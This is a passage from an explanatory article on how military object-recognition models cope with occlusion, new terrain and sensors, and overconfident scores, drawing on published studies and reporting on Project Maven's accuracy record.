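| New final layer | 84.0 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| Whole network retrained | 93.3 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

But the lower score is only partly an effect of the division. The new final layer made the model more accurate in clear pictures and light snow but less accurate as the snow thickened, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In 30 percent snow, the model with the new layer was right 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.1 percent for the untouched model. Which model is better depends on how much snow its user expects, so neither NAUC nor the plain average, which gives 95 percent cover as much weight as 5 percent, is enough to choose between them.

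Calling the fully retrained network "less robust" is misleading. Its robustness score for snow was almost ten points below the untouched model's, but it was right at least as often at every level of snow, so an army choosing between the two should still take the retrained one. It lost a larger share of its accuracy because it started with more. Van Woerden and colleagues partly acknowledge this, attributing the lower score to the definition of robustness.

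### Pasted cover and real cover

All of TNO's cover was flat grey and drawn by computer. Real snow is blurred and partly transparent, and a real hedge has its own colours and texture. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) dataset to test whether artificial cover is a fair substitute for real cover. The dataset has about 88,000 pictures in 23 classes, cropped from videos in which other things really blocked the view. Each object is labelled as uncovered, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. The researchers trained 14 versions of various networks on the uncovered pictures, then tested them on pictures with real cover and on uncovered pictures to which they had added artificial cover.

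The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the networks when more than half the object was hidden. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.

| Network | No cover | Real cover | Black boxes | Zebra-striped boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (older CNN) | 75.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.1 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 79.3 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
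| CompositionalNet (part-based) | 66.7 | 32.1 | 46.4 | 24.9 | 43.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 80.0 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 86.2 | 57.4 | 74.8 | 35.9 | 73.1 |
| Swin with Mixup (transformer) | 89.4 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 73.1 |

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial cover is a reasonable substitute for real cover when ranking models. A statistical test gave strong evidence that the rankings under different covers were related, and Swin with Mixup came first or close to it under every cover. But the test doesn't show that the rankings are the same. The plain ViT beat ResNet-50 with real cover but came last of the 14 models with every type of artificial cover.

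Accuracy on artificially covered objects was a poor predictor of accuracy on objects that were really hidden. Swin's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with black boxes than with real cover, while ViT's was 22 points lower. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with cover, since the really hidden objects appeared in other frames, perhaps with more blur or in odder poses.

An earlier experiment gives more reason to doubt rankings. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) pasted unrelated objects onto ImageNet photographs, hiding 10 to 30 percent of each, and Swin, a transformer, beat ConvNeXt by 9 to 11 points. Most of that lead disappeared when they photographed household objects on a table behind wooden blocks and cardboard. The smaller Swin led by 1.5 points, and the larger one trailed by 4.1. However, these photographs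 show only about 40 objects in one room, and the scoring was more lenient, accepting a correct name among a model's first five guesses.

The colour of whatever hides an object also affects recognition. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew lines in the same places over 80 photographs in black, in a colour from the object or in a colour from the scene. Older CNNs did worst with black lines and best with scene-coloured ones. People did best with black lines (87.4 percent correct) and worst with scene-coloured ones (85.5 percent), and most of the transformers tended the same way. A test that uses only black cover may therefore give a wrong estimate of how well an older CNN would recognise an object behind a bush.

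### People and models

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because neither people nor models can see the hidden part of an object. Kassaw and colleagues estimated how much by having twenty volunteers classify clear, fairly large pictures from IRUO, then dropping the two who did worst. The rest got 94.7 percent right when nothing was hidden, 86.2 percent when up to half the object was hidden and 80.0 percent when more than half was hidden. Swin with Mixup got 94.0, 83.7 and 77.2 percent of the same pictures right, less than three points behind people at each level. ResNet-50 fell to 58.7 percent when more than half the object was hidden.

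People did much better than Swin when the researchers drew grids and slanting lines over the pictures, though the two had been nearly tied when solid boxes hid the same share. Squares of up to four pixels also hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of eight or sixteen. Only five people took part in each of these tests, but the result agrees with TNO's findings for snow and rain. It suggests that much of the loss there came from the models and not from missing information.

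The best models already beat people on some other kinds of cover. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 students looked at distorted photographs for 2.5 seconds each and sorted them into 16 classes. When overlapping shapes or a clutter of small picture fragments covered the object, the best model far outperformed the best person. The researchers think the models probably used cues in the background, which people used less. Such cues help with photographs of fish and boats, but relying on them may be the same shortcut that fails when a tank moves to a new landscape.

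None of these comparisons with people used military vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues left the general class "vehicle" out of IRUO because it had too few pictures of uncovered vehicles. The volunteers also weren't trained analysts, who might do better on a half-hidden T-72 than members of the public.

### Training with hidden regions

The obvious remedy is to hide parts of the training pictures. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the squares removed, and its answers then changed much less often when they removed squares in the test. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) describes a related method, in which a network first learns to fill in missing patches. The paper reports that both methods clearly improved accuracy on pictures with missing patches, for a transformer as well as for ResNet-50. But the tests used much the same kind of cover as the training.

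Training on partly covered pictures helps much more when the coverings resemble those in the test. King and colleagues trained a small CNN with square patches over part of each picture, then tested it on pictures with patches in the picture's own colours. Accuracy rose from 61.6 percent to 62.3 percent after training with black patches, and to 65.7 percent after training with coloured ones. LAION-C reports the largest gain, from training a large transformer on the exact distortions in its test. Accuracy on pictures covered in fragments rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent.

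Gains on real cover are much smaller. Patch Mixing, which Lee and colleagues tested, replaces random squares of a training picture with squares from another picture and adjusts the label in proportion. It raised the smaller ConvNeXt's accuracy on the photographed household objects from 40.4 to 42.6 percent and left the larger one's at 48.4. The smaller Swin lost 1.7 points and the larger gained 3.9. CutMix, a similar method, lowered the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a CNN, from 49.6 to 48.0 percent on IRUO images where real cover hid more than half the object.

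Training of this kind may also stop helping when little of the object is visible. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) describes a model that was trained on pictures partly covered by random patches and then estimated which way an object was facing. It was the best of the models tested when 20 to 40 percent of the object was hidden and close to the best at 40 to 60 percent, but it fell behind at 60 to 80 percent. The other models had different training data, and at least one used larger pictures, so the patches may not be the reason it fell behind.

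Van Woerden and colleagues recommend training with rain streaks, grids and sliding blocks, but they didn't try it. It looks promising for snow and rain, where models do worse than people and so have room to improve, but training can't make a turret visible when it is behind a wall.

### Parts and outlines

Another approach is to build knowledge of parts into the model. CompositionalNet groups the features a CNN computes into clusters that roughly correspond to parts of objects, and assigns each region of the image either to an object or to whatever is covering it. In principle, it can recognise a tank from its tracks and ignore the hedge in front of it. It outperformed ordinary CNNs on an earlier set of images of vehicles behind artificial cover.

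In the IRUO test, CompositionalNet came last on objects behind real cover, with 32.1 percent correct when more than half the object was hidden, compared with 43.0 percent for the old VGG-16. It was also the weakest on objects without any cover. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that it struggled with the variety of IRUO's scenes and classes. The result shows that a design meant for hidden objects can lose to a better general-purpose network. Such a design might still work for an army interested in a dozen types of rigid vehicle, which is a simpler problem and closer to the one on which CompositionalNet had done well.

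Basu and colleagues added the vehicle's outline instead. Their software traced the silhouette, described each point's position relative to the others, and combined this description with a CNN's output. With ResNet-50 and half the vehicle behind cover, accuracy improved by about 12 percent. With VGG-16 the outline didn't help. At 75 percent cover, where the confusion between MRAPs and Humvees arose, the outline made recognition worse because the software was tracing the edge of the cover as much as the edge of the vehicle.

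### Several frames

A drone usually has several pictures of a target. Different parts of a vehicle come into view as it drives behind a row of trees or as the drone circles it, and software could combine these views. All the tests described here scored single pictures, including IRUO, which comes from video but has the models classify each frame separately. These studies therefore don't measure how much combining frames would help.

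The benefit of seeing different parts of a vehicle in separate frames depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a T-72 or a T-90. One frame shows only the turret, which makes a T-72 three times as likely as a T-90. A later frame shows only the hull, which independently favors a T-72 by the same ratio. Each frame alone gives a T-72 a probability of 0.75. Software that averages the two probabilities still gets 0.75, while software that multiplies the odds gets 9 to 1, or 0.90.

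Multiplying the odds from each frame is right only if the frames show different things. If the vehicle is parked behind a wall and the drone hovers, all ten frames show the same view of the turret. The correct probability is still 0.75, but multiplying the odds ten times gives more than 0.9999. More frames add evidence only if the drone or the vehicle moves.

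## New terrain, seasons, viewpoints and sensors

A detector can also miss a vehicle in plain view and in its usual paint if the landscape, season or camera differs from those in the training images. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that the project's models eventually worked well enough in the desert, but their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines. The objects there were different and the background was mostly green.

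A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions in the images it learned from. A distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the conditions in which people use the model. The remedy depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. In any one place, p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, p(y) how often each class occurs, and p(y|x) how likely each label is to be correct for a given image. Moving a model can change any of these:

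- The images change. p(x) is different, but p(y|x) stays the same. A T-72 in snow is still a T-72, but the training collection may contain hardly any snow. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- The frequency of the classes changes. p(y) is different, but p(x|y), the range of images that each class produces, stays the same. Tanks look as they did in training but are much rarer. The usual name is prior shift.
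- The right label for the same image changes. p(y|x) is different. A picture of a T-90 that meant "enemy" last month may now show a captured tank with a friendly crew. The usual name is concept shift.

Changed images can cause errors because a model learns p(y|x) correctly only where it has examples, not for every possible image. A model trained in a desert has no examples of snowy fields, so its predictions there can be badly wrong, just as the curve fitted through eleven points can swing wildly in a gap between them.

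A change in how common each class is also affects p(y|x), because a class that becomes rarer is a less likely explanation of a blurred image. But the change multiplies the odds of a class by the same factor for every image, so engineers who know the new frequencies can correct for it without taking new pictures. This correction doesn't work when T-90s are captured, because their capture changes the odds of "enemy" for pictures of T-90s but not for pictures of other tanks.

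### When targets are rare

A classifier's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of targets that set off an alarm. Its specificity is the share of other objects that don't. Suppose both are 95 percent everywhere. The table shows what happens when the classifier is used on 1,000 objects in places with different numbers of targets.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed targets | Share of alarms that are correct |
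|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 1 | 28% |

In every row, the classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 objects. Yet when only 2 percent of them are targets, nearly three alarms in four are false, because there are so many more objects that can cause a false alarm. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of objects that are targets, the share of correct alarms is

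sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

The first row gives the result for a test collection in which half the pictures show targets, but a patrol over farmland may be closer to the last row. For 95 percent of its alarms to be correct there, the classifier could raise only one false alarm among the 980 other objects, which is a specificity of about 99.9 percent.

The scores also need correcting. Suppose a score of 0.95 meant a 95 percent chance of a target, or odds of 19 to 1, where half the objects were targets. Where only 2 percent are targets, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds for that score are 19 to 49, a probability of 28 percent. An object would need an original score of 0.98 to have an even chance of being a target, but raising the threshold that far would cause more misses. The correction also depends on what share of the vehicles are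 targets, which an army that has just entered a district may not know. Analysts could estimate it by checking a random sample.

### Shared and captured vehicles

Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s, and both have put captured vehicles to use. Suppose 100 T-72s operate along one stretch of the front, 70 of them Russian and 30 Ukrainian, with the same paint and no visible markings. A good model may recognise every one as a T-72. Its images can't help with allegiance, because either army could have produced any of them. In symbols, p(x|Russian) = p(x|Ukrainian), so the odds after looking at the image are

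(70/30) × p(x|Russian) / p(x|Ukrainian) = (70/30) × 1.

If 100 tanks look identical in images, but 70 are Russian and 30 are Ukrainian, a rule that uses only the image must give them all the same label. The most accurate label is Russian, which is right 70 percent of the time but marks 30 Ukrainian crews as enemies. A sharper camera or a larger network can reduce these errors only by detecting a real difference between the tanks.

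Tanks often have a visible sign of which army they belong to, such as a painted letter, an unusual antenna or extra armour. But mud can cover a letter, and a newly captured tank still has the other army's equipment on it. A model that had learned to associate that equipment with the enemy would recognise it and mistake the captured tank for an enemy one.

Other information can settle whose tank it is. If a Russian T-72 is 20 times as likely as a Ukrainian one to be on a particular road, the odds that a tank detected there is Russian rise from 2.3 to about 47, a probability of 98 percent. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven displays the positions of friendly forces alongside detected objects. A drone that has lost its link has only the information loaded before launch, which won't show that a tank was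 captured that morning.

At sea, some American planners would rely on location even more heavily. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the argument that, in a war with China, commercial ships would have time to leave a section of sea and the military could treat whatever remained as hostile. The software would then only need to detect that something was there, without identifying the ship. Manson added that the United States would have to be very careful about its own vessels. The argument also holds only if every fishing crew hears the warning and can leave.

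### Project Maven's record

Most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from Manson, who spoke to its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, every Friday for a year. Her sources include both enthusiasts and sceptics, but her accuracy figures are second-hand, and she doesn't describe the tests behind them in her interviews.

The first models were adapted from commercial ones trained on very different pictures. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said they could initially recognise wedding cakes, bridal veils and grooms' suits. On military footage, they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. The viewpoint had changed as well as the subject. A wedding photographer usually stands a few metres away at eye level, while a drone films from above, at a distance where a person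 may be a few pixels tall.

In Somalia, where Maven was first deployed, the models processed each video frame separately and detected an object in some frames but not others. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the boxes flickered on and off, which distracted the operators. The operators soon stopped using the software. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections were still wrong after operators had begun to find the software useful. A share that high doesn't necessarily mean the models were poor at recognizing objects, since 72 percent of the alarms from the classifier in the table are false when targets are rare.

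The software also had some early successes. During one raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. In another case, a model quickly detected a farmer in a field that American forces were about to strike, while people took about 40 seconds to notice him. These cases show what the software could add, but nobody has published how often it missed people.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models couldn't recognise tanks or handle snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Snow is difficult because it can make a vehicle darker than the ground instead of lighter, while also covering the hull and hiding the edges of roads. A tank without its turret lacks one of its most distinctive parts.

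The Maven team obtained more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain their models. Scores began to recover, though Manson gave no figure. She told Bateman that the team set out to retrain the models overnight, and told The Wire China that the recovery took time. These accounts can both be true if the models needed many rounds of retraining. Images of one column on one road are a narrow sample, and could have taught the models to rely on the new background as a shortcut for detecting tanks.

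By May, about ten weeks after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, according to Kraus. Retraining was probably not the only cause of the delay. On its busiest day, the corps shared 267 locations. This shows that the system as a whole had become useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the models were, because people reviewed the detections and had other intelligence.

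In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. Models trained on these images recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On small drone boats, however, ocean spray on the lens sometimes stopped the software from tracking a vessel. Boats with only one camera are especially vulnerable, so fitting more lenses is part of the remedy. Manson told The Wire China that despite the enormous amount of data, accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

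She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones meant for a war in the Pacific. Poor vision was one reason, but the models also arrived late and were hard to install on many different drones, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

### The figures from 2024

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. As Air Force Times repeated them in March 2026, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. These figures describe models that are more than two years old, and the Pentagon has had time to retrain or replace them.

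Accounts differ on what the figures measured. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, gives 60 and 84 percent as the rates for identifying a tank, and 30 percent as Maven's rate in snow. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes the 60 percent as the rate for tanks in good weather.

If 60 percent is the models' rate in good weather, snow lowered it by about 30 points. If it is an average over all conditions, the rate in good weather must have been higher, so the drop in snow was larger. For example, if a fifth of the images came from bad conditions and the models got 30 percent of those right, they must have got 67.5 percent of the others right to average 60. The drop in snow would then be 37.5 points.

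None of these accounts explains whether "correctly identify" means finding a tank in a wide scene or naming one that somebody has already found. They also omit the number of images, the mix of satellite and drone pictures, the confidence threshold and the number of false alarms. The analysts may have had more time than the software, or different images, and Manson reports that the Maven team lacked a baseline for human accuracy. The 60 percent therefore can't be compared directly with the 30 percent from the Philippines.

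Newer accounts of Maven describe its speed and output more than its accuracy. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically and that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, but gives no error rate. The Pentagon's inspector general has completed its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, but the report and its single recommendation are classified.

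### Civilian detectors on new military footage

Liezenga and colleagues ran a more transparent test, although not on the detectors in Maven. They used footage from STORE, a European project that filmed military and civilian vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway. The test set contains 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. Only the project's partners have the footage, so the developers of the public detectors can't have trained on it.

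The researchers tested the detectors as downloaded. They then trained them further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures taken over Chinese cities and suburbs, and tested them again. The table gives mAP under the lenient rule for the larger versions of five detectors.

| Detector | Aerial footage, as downloaded | Aerial footage, after VisDrone | Ground footage, as downloaded | Ground footage, after VisDrone |
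|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 X | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| YOLO11 X | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE M | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

VisDrone contains no tanks or French countryside, so the better aerial scores probably came mostly from training on views from above. The same training lowered every score on ground footage, and YOLO11's fell by more than half. An army could avoid much of this loss by using one model for drones and another for trucks, because it knows where each camera is mounted.

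The test can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place or season, because all the aerial footage came from France, in mild weather with some rain, and all the ground footage came from Norway, partly in snow. The downloaded detectors scored higher on the Norwegian footage, but that doesn't mean snow is harmless, since the vehicles and people in the aerial footage were generally smaller.

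Object size had a very large effect on scores. Under the strict rule, the downloaded RT-DETR R101 scored 54.9 on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 7.7 on those smaller than 32 by 32. Training on VisDrone raised the small-object score only to 8.1. Most of what a reconnaissance drone looks for appears small in its footage, and no detector reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

### Whether large pretrained models have solved the problem

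A model pretrained on millions of web pictures might need no preparation for a new theatre, because it will have seen snow, jungle and probably tanks. The comparison gives this some support, since RT-DETR and YOLO-World, which had more varied pretraining than most of the other models, had the best overall scores without further training. But D-FINE came close after training only on MS COCO, a standard collection of 328,000 everyday pictures, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation.

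The occlusion study by Van Woerden and colleagues provides better evidence for the idea. The best CLIP-type model correctly named 88.5 percent of uncovered military vehicles without any labelled examples. The task was easier in one respect, because the model only had to name the vehicle, not find it in a wide scene. The photographs were also public, and the model may have been trained on some of them.

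Pretraining seems to have reduced the problem for clear photographs but not removed it for small vehicles in new military footage. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. This is plausible, but they didn't train a detector on such images, so they couldn't measure the benefit. Some of the low scores came from tiny objects that are hard to detect in any footage, and some from boxes that left out a tank's barrel.

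The CLIP study offers more direct support. Retraining one of its models on a small number of photographs of the 18 vehicles greatly improved the model's accuracy when the vehicles had no cover. The improvement would have been much smaller if large-scale pretraining had already been sufficient.

Larger vision-language models, which the comparison left for future work, might do better than the detectors it tested. A command centre could run one, but the computer on a cheap attack drone may not be powerful enough.

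### Local and synthetic pictures

The most direct remedy when images change is to collect pictures in the new place and retrain. Maven's experience shows why this is slow. The team had access to several years of old drone video but couldn't integrate it with current systems. It then asked service members to volunteer to label images, but their work was inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Labelling is now a large business, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for it.

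Armies can prepare for some changes. Winter comes at a known time, so engineers can film their own vehicles in snow months ahead. Pictures of an enemy's vehicles in the place where a war will start are much harder to get, and the collection of Chinese ship images is an attempt to get them in advance. Manson considers this preparation critical because an army may need the models most in the first days of a war, when a model that takes ten weeks to recover would be no help.

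Models also need ongoing retraining. Manson mentions "algorithmic drift", the tendency of models to become less accurate over time. A frozen network's weights don't change, so its accuracy drops because new images look less like the training images as leaves fall, equipment changes and the front shifts.

Synthetic pictures can fill some gaps before real ones are available. A simulator can render a tank in snow from any height and label it automatically. Liezenga and colleagues recommend the approach and cite earlier successes. Stein and colleagues' edited pictures of camouflage recovered less than half of the lost performance, which is a reason to keep expectations moderate. Neither team tested synthetic snow or new terrain.

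None of this helps with a captured tank, because new pictures of it would look just like the old ones. Someone has to update the information about which side is using it.

### Infrared and radar

Using a different sensor can avoid the effects of some changes. A thermal camera works in the dark, and a running engine stands out against snow in its images. The Maven platform displays radar images alongside drone video, so an analyst can turn to one when the other fails.

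Switching to a new sensor also causes a distribution shift. In a thermal image, paint may not show up and the engine may be the brightest part of the vehicle, so a model trained on colour video needs new examples. Thermal images also vary with the time of day. A tank parked through a cold night may be nearly as cold as the ground, while rocks that have been in the sun may be warmer than the tank.

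Radar doesn't solve the terrain problem either. A-ConvNet, tested on MSTAR, and Shaya's network for civilian vehicles both lost much of their accuracy in new scenes.

A second sensor can still be very useful when targets are rare. Suppose engineers pair the classifier that is right in 28 percent of its alarms with a radar classifier that has the same sensitivity and specificity and makes independent errors. If the system requires both to agree, on average it correctly reports 18 of the 20 targets, one fewer than the first classifier alone, and raises between two and three false alarms instead of 49. About 88 percent of its alarms are then correct. The gain will be smaller if both models were trained on images from the same country, because new terrain can then mislead both at once.

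## Confidence scores on unfamiliar images

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a low confidence score, because software can discard it or pass it to a person. In a test the US Air Force disclosed in 2021, the wrong answers came with high scores. Engineers trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time but its confidence was 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

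The Air Force published very little about the test. Simpson didn't name the program or the sensors, give the number of images or explain whether the 90 percent figure was an average. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the errors. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, which is only partly fair because the usual way of computing confidence also makes such errors likely.

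### How a classifier computes its confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class on its list. Most classifiers convert these into confidence scores with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

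Suppose the classes are tank, truck and bus, and an image gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "tank" gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 93.6 percent. Another image gets −6, −9 and −10. Its exponentials are tiny, but "tank" still gets 93.6 percent because the percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, which are the same for both images.

If the image instead shows a missile launcher, which isn't on the list, the three percentages must still add up to 100, so one class gets at least a third. If the launcher's tracks put "tank" three points ahead of "truck" and four ahead of "bus", the result is again "tank" at 93.6 percent. The score only compares the listed classes with each other, so it can be high even if none of them fits.

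Detectors can avoid labeling an unfamiliar object as a known class by treating that part of the image as background. Many also score each class separately, so every score can be low. But if a detector was trained on tanks and not launchers, a launcher still has much more in common with a tank than with a field, so a low score is far from certain. Adding an "other" class helps mainly with objects that resemble the examples engineers put in it.

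### Calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, a well-calibrated model gets 80 percent right. Evaluators usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number, and the last part is the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence.

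If all the Air Force program's scores were near 0.9, they would fall into one bin, and the error would be |0.25 − 0.90|, or 0.65. If the scores varied more but averaged 0.9, the error would be at least 0.65.

An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a commander considers a wrong identification four times as bad as a right one is good. Acting on an answer then makes sense only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If 90 percent of answers are actually right, acting on 100 of them produces a net gain of 50 (90 − 4 × 10). If only 25 percent are right, it produces a net loss of 275 (25 − 4 × 75).

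Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If the Air Force program had given every answer a score of 0.25, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "tank" drops from 93.6 to 73.6 percent. A T below 1 raises confidence. Engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on a set of labelled images held back from training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model gives the same answers.

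Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence, but the right amount of correction depends on the images, and engineers usually have only familiar ones when they choose the temperature, T. Even an enormous T can't lower the top score of a three-class model below 33 percent, so it couldn't calibrate such a model if only 25 percent of its answers were right.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested the method on 80 distorted versions of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared it with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the median calibration error over the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

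| Collection | Measure | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but its error grew quickly as the distortion increased. The ensemble did better, probably because its members tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, which lowers the average score. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need five times the computing of one, which is a lot for a cheap drone.

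Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent network designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. As distortion increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence on familiar pictures that had offset this fall in accuracy. At the two most severe levels of distortion, one of the networks, EVA, was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it. The pattern may not carry over to military images, since the paper's results on medical images differed from those on ImageNet.

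In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes, including new hospitals and new wildlife camera sites, instead of artificial distortion. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembling improved the calibration of both. For single models, choosing the temperature T using some unrelated texture images alongside the familiar ones also helped, though it often worsened calibration on familiar images. The same method tended to hurt the calibration of ensembles.

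The evidence closest to a drone's view is less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 pretrained models classified satellite and aerial scenes under five levels of simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent without cloud to 34 percent at the third level and 15 percent at the fifth, yet the models stayed overconfident. At the third level, temperature scaling slightly increased the average calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on overhead images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

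Ensembles helped only a little in this test. One likely reason is that the researchers retrained only the final layer, so all the members used the same image features. Another kind of final layer, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. A model's calibration on clear images was almost no help in predicting its rank under cloud. The clouds were artificial and the classes were kinds of scene, not vehicles, so the exact figures won't transfer to targeting.

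Researchers are still improving training methods. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports one with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of distortion, but the tests used small images from CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

Engineers can add a separate check for out-of-distribution images instead of correcting the confidence score. The simplest check flags any image whose top softmax score is low. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes a trial of this check on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers trained A-ConvNet on five vehicle types and treated the rest as unknown. The top score clearly separated some unknown vehicles from the known ones, but other unknown vehicles had scores that overlapped with those of known vehicles,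 so a threshold that worked for one set of unknown vehicles failed for another.

A second check uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. The "energy" of an image is −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]. The image with scores of 4, 1 and 0 and the one with −6, −9 and −10 have identical confidence, but their energies are −4.1 and 5.9. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the level, because adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the training error. A high energy therefore suggests that an image is unfamiliar but doesn't prove it.

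A third check measures how far a new image is from the training images. Just before its final layer, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, and similar images usually have similar lists. Software can flag a new image if its list is too far from even the nearest training image's list. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with heavy noise added, and set the distance threshold to flag about 1 percent of familiar images.

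The check flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise. The table shows its results on vehicles for the copies with the lowest and highest accuracy on a validation set of real images.

| Test images | Weakest copy: flagged | Weakest copy: correct | Best copy: flagged | Best copy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, noise added | 1.6% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
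| Simulated, no added noise | 66.2% | 98.4% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 30.2% | 69.0% | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real, viewing angle of about 30° | 87.7% | 26.3% | 95.6% | 80.7% |

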